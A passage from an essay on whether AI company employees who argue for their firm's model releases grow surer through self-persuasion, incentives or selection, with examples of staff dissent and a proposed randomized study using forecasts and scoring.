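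Staff can also lose money by criticising their employer. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which put about $2 million of vested equity at risk. According to AIWI, that was 85% of his family's net worth. In the Movchan survey, 40% of those who explained their silence said they were afraid of losing equity or vesting. Equity could make staff sound supportive without changing their private opinions, or it could give them a motive to believe that a release is fine.

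Kiesler and Sakumura's experiment complicates the second possibility, because the students who were paid more to read out their own opinion were easier to talk out of it afterwards. Ruth could likewise tell herself that she writes these posts because it's her job, but the parallel is loose because her salary isn't a fee for any one post.

These explanations can all be true of the same company, and even of the same person. If an employee sounds surer this year than last, that alone is poor evidence that arguing caused the change.

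### What about staff who move against their employer?

Much of what happened in 2026 suggests that defending a company doesn't reliably lock people into its course. Staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which their employers liked, but they also did things their employers had less reason to like. For example, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

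OpenAI staff also objected to the company's links with Leading the Future, a political fund to which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million. One employee told Transformer that colleagues had pressed the head of global affairs about these links at a tense meeting in May (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees gave more than $215,000 to a rival fund that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules. Such donations are better evidence of disagreement than signatures on a letter that a competitor's chief executive also signed.

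All this shows that people can work at an AI company and still oppose it. This is weaker evidence about people who argue for the company, because those who resigned or donated probably weren't writing its launch posts. The executives are a closer test, since they regularly defend their companies in public. In September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down alongside its rivals, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. But both had warned about the dangers for years, and both want companies to slow down together, which a person can want without regretting any of their own company's releases.

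Signing a letter is advocacy too, so whatever hardens Ruth's view should also harden the signatories' views. Most of them signed a text that others had written, much as Kiesler and Sakumura's students did. If signing had any effect, it would make them more resistant to changing their minds. Others added comments giving their own reasons for signing. In one early version of the list, 267 of 1,134 signatories were anonymous. If public commitment matters, they should find it easiest to change their minds, because they had made none.

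Danny Sawyer of Google signed the letter on pacing AI research, though he thinks that deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. If colleagues ask him to defend the letter, he will be arguing for something he only partly believes.

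The conditions for group polarization exist on this side as well. The Irish Times describes AI workers meeting in encrypted chats and at private dinners, where some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. People who talk mostly to others with the same fears, and repeat the same claims in letter after letter, may grow surer than their evidence warrants. Coxon called his own change of mind "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually "snapped", and said that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had made him more worried. His account fits gradual self-persuasion and a sensible response to bad news equally well. Anyone who discounts Ruth's opinion because she has been arguing for it all year should also discount the opinion of a signatory who has done so.

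### How could a study tell the explanations apart?

To find out whether writing defences hardens staff's views, a study would have to choose the writers at random and record everyone's views beforehand. Comparing staff who already write defences with staff who don't wouldn't settle the question, because managers presumably pick people who already support the decisions.

Before a release, everyone who works on it would privately forecast events that can later be checked. Ruth might say there is a 65% chance that the company won't have to withdraw or restrict the model within six months. She would also rate the release from 0 to 100 and her certainty from 1 to 7. An outside body would date the answers, so nobody would have to rely on her memory later, and keep them from her managers, so she could be honest.

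The researchers would then randomly assign a third of the staff to write the case for release, a third to assess the release for the same amount of time without taking a side, and a third to do unrelated work. Everyone would answer the questions again. They would then read the strongest objection that anyone in the company could write and answer a third time, to measure their resistance to it. The researchers would question everyone again after three months, including people who had left the company.

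| If staff sound surer because of ... | ... the forecasts and ratings should show |
|---|---|
| Arguing for the release | Writers move more than people who assessed it or did other work |
| Thinking about the release | Writers and assessors move equally, and more than people who did other work |
| Hiring | New recruits are keener than existing staff from their first answer |
| Departures | The average rises, but the people who stay don't change |
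| Inside information or changed facts | All three groups move together, and their forecasts become more accurate |
| Pay | Private answers are more doubtful than public statements, or people with more equity become surer in all three groups |

After six months, the researchers could also check whether any extra confidence was justified. A common method is to square the gap between each forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and then average the results, so lower scores are better. Suppose writing the memo raises people's confidence from 65% to 85%. If the events they forecast happen 65% of the time, their average score worsens from 0.23 to 0.27, and writing the memo only made them overconfident. If the events happen 85% of the time, their score improves from 0.17 to 0.13, and writing the memo made their forecasts more accurate.

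Without the first set of answers, the study would need about 400 people in each group, as many as a direct test of whether arguing adds anything to the effect of thinking alone. With those answers, researchers can adjust for what people already thought, so about 140 people per group would be enough if first and second answers correlate at 0.8. Few companies could spare 420 people to fill three groups for one release, but they could randomly assign staff again at each release and combine the results.

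Some problems would remain. People in the other two groups would read the memos, which would make the effect of writing look smaller than it is. Making a forecast might commit people to it, so some randomly chosen participants should skip the first round. Full anonymity of the kind AIWI offers would make it impossible to link a person's answers over time unless participants used a private code. Company lawyers may object before the study starts, because a dated file of employees' doubts about a model would be very useful to somebody suing over it.
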